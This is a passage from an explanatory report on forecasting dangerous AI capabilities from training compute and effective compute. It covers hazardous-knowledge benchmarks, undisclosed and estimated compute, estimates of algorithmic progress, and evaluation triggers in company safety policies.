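*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models' training compute with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The paper covered 26 models and found or estimated the training compute of 21. It used the Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical and −100% when one is the exact reverse of the other.

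| WMDP subject | Correlation with training compute | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −91.1% | −87.5% |
| Chemistry | −83.0% | −81.1% |
| Cybersecurity | −85.7% | −86.0% |

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability, so they scored every test so that a higher score meant a safer model. The correlations are negative because a model's WMDP score falls as it answers more of the hazardous questions correctly. A correlation of −91.1% therefore means that models with more training compute nearly always knew more hazardous biology. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

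This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge rises with compute, but it doesn't give a date when models will cross a danger threshold. A ranking shows which models know more but not how much more, so there is no slope to extend. The models also ranged from half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters, and almost any knowledge test would put models that far apart in roughly the right order. They are all from 2024 or earlier, and answering questions about pathogens is much easier than guiding a novice through making one.

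The same study found that resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, correlated only weakly with compute (−9% to −23%). Attackers' success depends more on their effort, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which success follows a power law in the number of attempts. A trend over compute can therefore help predict a model's knowledge, but not how easily a user can get past its safeguards.

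More recently, *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the knowledge required for professional cybersecurity certificates. Larger models generally scored higher, but size did not fully determine the scores. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B did much better than Llama 2 70B, which is almost the same size, and Qwen3 14B came close to Llama 3.1 405B.

The comparison uses parameters, a poor substitute for compute. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, so Llama 3.1 70B had roughly eight times the training compute of Llama 2 70B, and some of its lead must come from that. Compute is much less likely to explain the result for Qwen3 14B, which would have had to train on about 450 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times Meta's total, to use as much as Llama 3.1 405B did. Unless the questions were too easy to separate strong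 models, Qwen3's developer got far more cyber knowledge out of each FLOP.

A harder test also showed that a very large model can be far from the frontier of a dangerous skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters. On ExploitBench, which asks models to attack 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The developers of the closed models don't publish their size or training compute, so those models may simply have had more compute. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) argues more generally that scaling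 laws based on size need supplementing before they are useful in security.

### Why the line falls behind later models

Developers keep finding better ways to train, so a model from 2026 usually scores higher than one from 2022 that used the same compute. A fit on compute alone cannot represent this improvement. Pimpale and colleagues note that a forecast based on a single model family underestimates future scores because it leaves out the progress that later families will make.

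An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute doubles the time horizon twice within any family, and better methods double it once more every two years. The best model of 2022 used 10²⁴ FLOP and had a horizon of 15 minutes. The best model of 2024 used 10²⁵ FLOP, so its horizon had doubled three times, to 2 hours. One forecaster fits a line to the 2024 family and finds two doublings per tenfold increase in compute. Another draws a line through the best models of 2022 and 2024 and finds three. The table compares their forecasts for two possible models in 2026.

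| Compute of the 2026 model | Its horizon | Forecast from the 2024 family | Forecast from the 2022 and 2024 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The forecast based on a single model family is too low in both cases. The forecast based on two generations is exactly right for the larger model, but only because it counts gains from better methods as gains from compute. This error goes unnoticed as long as compute grows tenfold every two years, but becomes visible when a developer makes a better model without using more compute.

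### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. On a plot of coding scores against compute, a line through the two models would slope downwards.

Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. A forecaster who relied on that pattern would have predicted far too much compute, and too little ability at the compute OpenAI did use. The two errors might still have offset each other and given about the right crossing date, but only by luck.

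Adding a third model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, can give a different order for each of release date, training compute and coding ability. Claude 3.6 Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4.5 and came out four months before it, and GPT-5 came out after both. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If he is right, GPT-4.5 is the weakest of the three at coding, although it used the most training compute.

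GPT-4.5's benchmark scores are consistent with more training compute still improving models. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits benchmark scores to pre-training compute for eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, too short a period for methods to change much. The post then extrapolates to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 scored about as well as predicted, or better. This is only one model, and the trend comes from another company's models, but the result is what one would expect if pre-training remained useful and OpenAI then found a cheaper way to make progress.

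Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI thinks this changed around September 2024, when new reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, applied in post-training, let developers reach the same performance with less pre-training compute. It estimates the reduction at roughly tenfold, though the figure varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could not apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 in time, because the company lacked the experiments and data this would have required and its competitors were catching up.

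The same shift affected the whole industry. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over the same period. The biggest models were often not the best. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals.

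The date a forecaster derives from a compute threshold depends heavily on how fast compute is assumed to grow. Suppose the fit places a dangerous capability threshold at 100 times the training compute of today's best model. Developers would reach that amount in just under three years at the growth rate of the largest training runs, but would need more than ten years at the growth rate of the best models after GPT-4. The later date would be badly misleading, because those models were improving quickly for reasons that training compute doesn't capture.

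Epoch AI expected the divergence to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute, and any further increase would then raise the total. Epoch AI also pointed out that "training compute" is hard to define even with full information. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's total. Outsiders also lack full information. OpenAI has not published compute figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the claim that GPT-5 used less is an estimate.

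## Undisclosed and estimated training compute

Most leading AI companies keep their compute figures secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine questions about compute. The developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least. Some companies have also become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

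Some of these companies also withhold figures that outsiders could use to estimate training compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, training data sizes or training times of several of their largest models.

Regulators may know more about a model's training compute than the public does. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risks". Its developer must notify the European Commission when the model passes that level, and must keep technical documentation that states the training compute. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but the Act does not require the developer to publish the figure.

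### How many of the figures are estimates

Epoch AI has listed 33 models, released up to about mid-2025, that it believes were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The table sorts them by the evidence for each compute figure.

| Basis of the figure | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reported it | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameters and training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
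| Benchmark scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Chips, training time, spending or comparison with other models | 8 | GPT-4, Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| No figure | 8 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The only reported figure came from Inflection AI, a start-up. None of the seven models in the second row comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year after Grok 4. A forecaster who needs a compute figure for the best closed models of 2026 cannot tell whether growth has slowed or some developer has trained a much larger model and kept its compute secret.

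### Estimating compute from the training run

When a developer has published enough detail, Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute as 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a sparse model, N includes only the parameters that are active for each token. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, would take 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters would give a figure 20 times too high.

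A second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Chips in large training runs typically reach 30–50% of their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data. This share is called utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its method, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. A V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, it would be two-thirds higher.

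A chip's peak speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number, and developers don't always state the precision. Epoch AI thinks this kind of missing detail could change the compute estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, by a factor of four. For GPT-4, even the number of chips and the training time come from second-hand reports.

Outsiders can also estimate training compute from spending. Suppose a company says it spent $30 million on training a model, and that a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second rents for $2 an hour. The money buys 15 million chip-hours, or 5.4 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At 35% utilisation, that gives about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

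Companies rarely disclose exact training costs. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It lists 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

It may also be unclear what a reported cost covers. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which it spent $4 million on data processing and $2 million on the final pre-training run. Converting the whole sum into FLOP would overstate the pre-training compute fivefold.

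### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer gives too few details about a training run, Epoch AI may estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. It takes the median of these values across benchmarks.

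To test the method, Epoch AI held back the known compute of some models and estimated it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error was larger for DeepSeek-V2, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP but actually used 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because the extra inference compute raises their scores. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, because newer models use better methods, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

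Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can help a regulator judge whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but a forecaster who fits scores against them is reasoning in a circle. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a closed model scores 24 points more than a model known to have used 10²⁵ FLOP. The trend would put its compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. If it actually used 10²⁶ FLOP and gained the other 12 points from better methods, it would fall exactly on the old line when plotted at 10²⁷ and seem to confirm the trend. Plotted at 10²⁶, it would be 12 points above the line, and the forecaster would see that methods had improved.

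Fitting a different score, such as a cybersecurity test, against compute estimated from general benchmark scores is still partly circular, because models that do well on general benchmarks tend to do well on other tests too. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and its database records how it made each estimate so that users can filter them out.

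The method of estimation matters for GPT-4.5. Its scores roughly fitted tmychow's prediction for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI used the scores to estimate GPT-4.5's compute at only three times GPT-4's. If GPT-4.5 did use ten times the compute, plotting it at Epoch AI's figure would make pre-training look more effective than it was.

### Open models stay on the plot and closed ones drop out

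Excluding the models with no usable figure skews the sample, because they are disproportionately the strongest closed models. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues graded, only five disclosed the size of their training data. Four of these (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) release their models' weights, and the fifth was Writer. Outsiders can therefore calculate training compute mostly for open models. Denain notes that his trend lines leave out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because he had no compute estimates for them.

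Compute figures are missing for models at every level of the field. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports 70 notable new base models (models produced by a new pre-training run) for 2023, only 44 of which had a known compute figure. A forecaster who takes data from Epoch AI's website may not notice the gap because the interactive plot shows only models that have compute estimates, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

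Suppose that closed models have twice the time horizon of open models trained with the same compute, and that a tenfold increase in compute quadruples the horizon in both groups. A line fitted to the open models has the right slope for closed models but gives half their horizon, so it reaches any threshold at about 3.2 times the compute that closed models need. If compute grows fivefold a year, the predicted crossing is about nine months late. If the closed models' lead widens as compute grows, the line is also too shallow, and the delay is longer for more distant thresholds.

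A single missing model has the largest effect when it would have been the last point on the line. Suppose four models have these horizons:

| Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 hour |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32 hours |

A line fitted to all four models rises by 2.3 doublings per order of magnitude of compute and reaches a horizon of 128 hours at 10²⁸ FLOP. If the developer of the largest model keeps its compute secret, the line through the other three rises by only 2 doublings and reaches 128 hours at 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The forecast date for that horizon is again about nine months later. The forecaster can still see that the missing model's 32-hour horizon is far longer than the others', but can't tell whether the developer used far more compute or better methods.

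Leaving out a model can also make the forecast date earlier. If the missing model had used a lot of compute for a modest gain, as GPT-4.5 apparently did in coding, the trend line fitted without it would be too steep.

### Errors in the estimates flatten the slope

Epoch AI labels its estimates Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning that their 90% intervals extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in either direction. The Confident label covers reported figures and estimates that need few assumptions, while Speculative estimates often rest on guesses about the chips and training time.

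Random errors in compute don't average out when we fit a line. They move points left or right but leave the scores unchanged, so the same rise in scores is spread over a wider range of apparent compute. If the errors are unrelated to the true compute, then on average

fitted slope = true slope × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the models' true compute and e is the standard deviation of the error, both in orders of magnitude. Suppose s is 0.6, so about two-thirds of the models lie within a factor of four of the average. The table assumes that every figure in the fit has the same label and that the errors are normally distributed.

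| Label | 90% interval | e | Fitted slope ÷ true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 0.9 | 31% |

Even for compute estimates with the most reliable label, errors flatten the fitted line of capability against training compute by a fifth. If a threshold requires 100 times the compute of today's best model, a forecaster who extends the flattened line from that model will estimate about 320 times. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the forecast date will be almost nine months too late.

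Errors in compute estimates flatten the slope less when the models are spread more widely in compute. If the standard deviation of log compute is 1.5 instead of 0.6, errors of 0.3 leave 96% of the slope. A long series that runs from small early models to the largest recent ones therefore has little flattening. The flattening is worst in short series of recent models, which forecasters use to measure the current pace. The best models after GPT-4 were especially close together in compute.

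A forecaster who can estimate e can undo the flattening by dividing the fitted slope by the percentage in the table. This correction doesn't work for compute figures that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, because their errors depend on the scores. A model that did unusually well for its compute gets too high a compute estimate, which pulls the slope towards that of the older curve.

### Company-wide compute as a substitute

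Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute more precisely than the compute of one of its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that five developers use for research, training and serving customers, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The figures draw on financial filings, analysts' estimates, companies' statements about electrical power and Epoch AI's own study of data centres.

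| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between the AI labs and other uses. These intervals still extend by a factor of only about 1.6 in either direction, compared with 3 for the most reliable label on a single model.

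OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that computing capacity grew 17-fold over the two years, more than power did, because newer chips do more work for the same power.

It is difficult to estimate one model's training compute from a company's total compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If we count each H100 as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assume 35% utilisation, the research half of its December fleet could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. This is a rough ceiling for a 90-day training run on that half. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs,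 and it sees the same pattern at other labs. If a company raised the final run's share of its research compute from 10% to 30%, the model's training compute would triple without the company adding any chips.

Companies can therefore rank differently by total compute than by largest training run. SpaceXAI, the current name of xAI, has the smallest total in the table but developed Grok 4, the largest model with a known training compute figure. Rivals may have trained larger models in secret, but the company-wide totals don't show whether they did.

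Company-wide compute includes work that the training figure leaves out, such as post-training and the experiments that lead to better methods. This makes it a reasonable axis for one company's progress over several years, provided that the forecaster can separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers. But all the models that a company releases in one year fall at almost the same point on this axis, and OpenAI's public record has only three year-end points to fit.

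## Effective compute as the axis

Effective compute adds in the improvements in method that training compute leaves out:

log (effective compute) = log (training compute) + log (accumulated algorithmic progress)

Accumulated algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for the same performance since a chosen reference year. If methods improve by a factor of g every year, then t years after the reference year

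effective compute = training compute × g^t

Suppose methods improve threefold a year and the reference year is 2024. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount a developer would have needed to match it with 2024 methods. A different reference year would shift every model along the axis by the same distance without changing the crossing date.

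The term "algorithmic progress" is imprecise because the estimates also include gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers "software progress" for this reason and suggests that data probably accounts for a large share of it.

Correcting for better methods fixes the forecasts in the invented example from the section on training compute. In that example, a tenfold increase in compute doubles the time horizon twice, and better methods double it once more every two years. One doubling has the same effect as half an order of magnitude of compute, so two years of better methods are equivalent to about 3.2 times as much compute. With 2022 as the reference year, the best model of 2022 stays at 10²⁴ FLOP and the best model of 2024 moves from 10²⁵ to 10²⁵·⁵. A line through the two rises at the true rate of two doublings per order of magnitude. The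 two possible models of 2026 move to 10²⁷ and 10²⁶, where the line correctly predicts horizons of 16 hours and 4 hours. Neither line over raw compute predicted both.

The example works because we chose the value of the better methods ourselves. A real forecaster has to estimate it.

### Three ways to estimate algorithmic progress

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3× a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text, mostly Wikipedia articles. It took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss and let the value of each parameter and each training token grow exponentially with the publication date. Since compute is roughly 6 · N · D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The fit implied that the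 compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

From 2014 to 2023, this rate would compound to a factor of about 22,000, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows a saving that large. Developers also adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The fit also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

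Anson Ho, the first author of that study, also led one that used general capability scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one score for each of 179 models, a method that Epoch AI also uses for its capability index. They then assumed that

S = k · ln F + b

where S is the score, F is the training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and they had enough data for three families: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, every year.

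This figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20. The less extra compute adds to the score, the more of the improvement the formula attributes to better methods. Across the three families, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best methods for their time (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

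MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. MIRI is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its researcher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, in steps of five points. For each level, the researcher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. By this method, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average of the levels.

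The estimated yearly fall in compute needed ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold across capability levels, because some of the trend lines rest on a few models released within months of each other. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those two models, the researcher got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still considers the figures too high, partly because developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks. Missing compute data may also inflate the figures. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but it was left out because its compute is unknown.

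| Estimate | Performance held fixed | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | General capability score | The most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Score on a benchmark index | The cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | Capability in general | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

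The range in MIRI's row is for the researcher's overall guess of 20× for the following year. That range and the one in the last row are 80% intervals, so the table understates how uncertain those two estimates are compared with the 2024 estimate.

### The frontier and the followers

Much of the gap between 3× and 60× exists because the estimates measure different things. The two studies led by Ho measure how much improved methods add at the frontier of capability. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can reach a level that someone has already reached. Those developers can train a small model on text written by a larger one, a technique called distillation, whereas a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied and took 3% of the compute to train.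 The smaller model's total leaves out the compute used for the larger one, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress.

A forecast of the first model to cross a dangerous capability threshold therefore needs the frontier rate. The catch-up rate helps to forecast when many other developers will be able to train a model with the same capability. If the first model needs 10²⁶ FLOP and catch-up progress is 16-fold a year, another developer could match it a year later with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

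The estimates also differ in how much post-training they include. The 2024 study excludes it, while the others capture some of it through benchmark scores. Very few developers publish their post-training compute, so nobody has a reliable trend for it. Epoch AI's 10× figure is an informal guess by one of its researchers, who adds that the guess might change from day to day.

### Using the same multiplier for the past and the future

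An uncertainty between 3× and 6× often cancels out of a forecast. In the first section's example, the model has a 2-hour horizon, the threshold is 32 hours and the doubling time is 8 months. The model's predecessor from two years earlier had a 15-minute horizon, and compute grew fivefold a year between the two.

With a multiplier of 3×, effective compute has grown 15-fold a year, or 225-fold over the two years. The horizon doubled three times in that period, so each doubling took about 0.78 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Four more doublings take 3.1 orders of magnitude, so the threshold is at about 1,400 times today's effective compute. At 15-fold a year, developers will reach it in 32 months.

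With a multiplier of 6×, effective compute has grown 30-fold a year, or 900-fold over the two years. The same three doublings now span more of the axis, and the threshold moves out to about 8,700 times today's effective compute. But developers also move along the axis faster, so they still reach the threshold in 32 months. The date changes only if the forecaster fits the past with one multiplier and projects the future with another.

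| Multiplier for the past | Multiplier for the future | Threshold, relative to today's effective compute | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1,400× | June 2029 |
| 6× | 6× | 8,700× | June 2029 |
| 3× | 6× | 1,400× | November 2028 |
| 6× | 3× | 8,700× | February 2030 |

Using 3× for the past and 6× for the future moves the crossing by seven or eight months. A forecaster may have a good reason to do this, such as evidence that AI assistance has sped up research. But it is a mistake if the 3× comes from a study of pre-training and the 6× from a newer study of benchmark scores, because the difference then mostly reflects what the two studies measured.

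The table also shows that an amount of effective compute means little without its multiplier. Two forecasters using different multipliers could put a threshold at 1,400 and 8,700 times today's level and still predict the same date.

The cancellation depends on steady growth in training compute. If compute has grown by the same factor every year, effective compute depends only on the date, and the forecast matches a trend over release dates. The axis adds information when compute departs from its trend, because a forecaster can then account for an unusually large or small training run separately from its date. The multiplier matters in that case, because training compute accounts for 59% of the yearly growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) at 3× but only 47% at 6×. A slowdown in compute would therefore delay the crossing by more under the lower multiplier.

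### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A single yearly multiplier assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models of two designs, the Transformer, which today's language models use, and the LSTM, which was standard before it. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design.

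Most other improvements behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues built an older version of the Transformer by undoing four later changes. Its loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern version's, so those changes save a roughly constant share of compute at any size. At small scale, all the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold, far below the 22,000-fold reduction in the 2024 study.

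They then extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023 and could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that save more compute at larger scale: the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, and Hoffmann and colleagues' better split of compute between parameters and training tokens. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress together might be only 20-fold.

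Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so applying the result to models near 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Other work supports the general finding, though. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's compute saving at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and according to the 2024 study, some recent methods might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models. It is fairly safe to conclude that the value of at least one major method depends on scale, but how much this matters for the largest models of 2026 is unknown.

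The correction for better methods therefore depends on a model's compute as well as its date. If we apply a multiplier estimated at the frontier to a small model, we place the model too far right on the effective compute axis, and the trend line overstates what it can do.

The measured rate also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency of a series of sparse Transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. It grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, which gives a growth rate of zero. A forecaster who wants to know how much new methods will improve on today's should use today's methods as the baseline. The rate measured against LSTMs mostly reflects developers scaling up an old invention, and it would fall if they stopped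 scaling.

Combining this axis with scaled compute risks counting a gain twice. Scaled compute already adjusts for a poor split between parameters and tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues' total includes a factor of 3.7 for a better split. Multiplying scaled compute by that total would therefore count the better split again.

### The circularity objection

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from capability, and forecasters then use it to predict capability. In the extreme case this is plainly circular, as the formula in the 2025 study shows. Suppose we calculate b for each model separately, as b = S − k · ln F. Compared with a reference model whose quality is b₀, the accumulated algorithmic progress is e^((b − b₀) / k). Adding its logarithm to that of training compute gives

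ln (effective compute) = ln F + (b − b₀) / k = (S − b₀) / k

Training compute F drops out, leaving only the capability score on a different scale, so every model falls exactly on a straight line. We can't learn from this perfect fit whether compute predicts capability.

Using a single yearly multiplier for all models is less circular, because a model can still fall above or below the line. But a good fit is still weak evidence for the axis, because researchers chose the multiplier to account for the rise in scores that compute did not explain.

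One reply is that the parts of the estimate come from separate sources. In 2025, Ho and colleagues calculated capability scores from benchmark results, without using dates or compute, and took k from differences within model families. They therefore did not assume the roughly linear relation they found between the scores and the logarithm of compute. Their 2024 study used the loss on ordinary text, which is very different from a test of hacking. A forecaster who estimates the multiplier from text and uses it to predict cyber scores is making a prediction that can fail.

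However, better methods may not help every skill equally, so a multiplier estimated from text could be too low for programming, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning, and too high for laboratory biology. Estimating the multiplier from cyber scores avoids this problem but brings back the circularity. A forecaster can remove that circularity by fixing the multiplier using older models and then checking the forecast against newer ones. Experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues provide another check, because they compare old and new methods without fitting a trend over time.

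### Effective compute in company safety policies

AI companies have also used effective compute to decide when to retest a model for dangerous capabilities. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, committed the company to run its evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

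Anthropic later lengthened the interval to six months, because a three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), either of two changes since the last full assessment triggers a new one:

- The model performs better on automated tests in risky domains by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
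- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation have accumulated.

Anthropic counts improvements made after pre-training in calendar time because, it says, it has no metric that would estimate their effect more precisely. Even with full access to its own compute records, the company fell back on dates for this part of progress.

Google DeepMind similarly combined the two measures. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to set the pass mark of its "early warning evaluations" low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round. This requires a short-range forecast of how far capability could rise over a sixfold increase in effective compute.

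The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows:

| Trigger | Growth of 9× a year | Growth of 15× a year | Growth of 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
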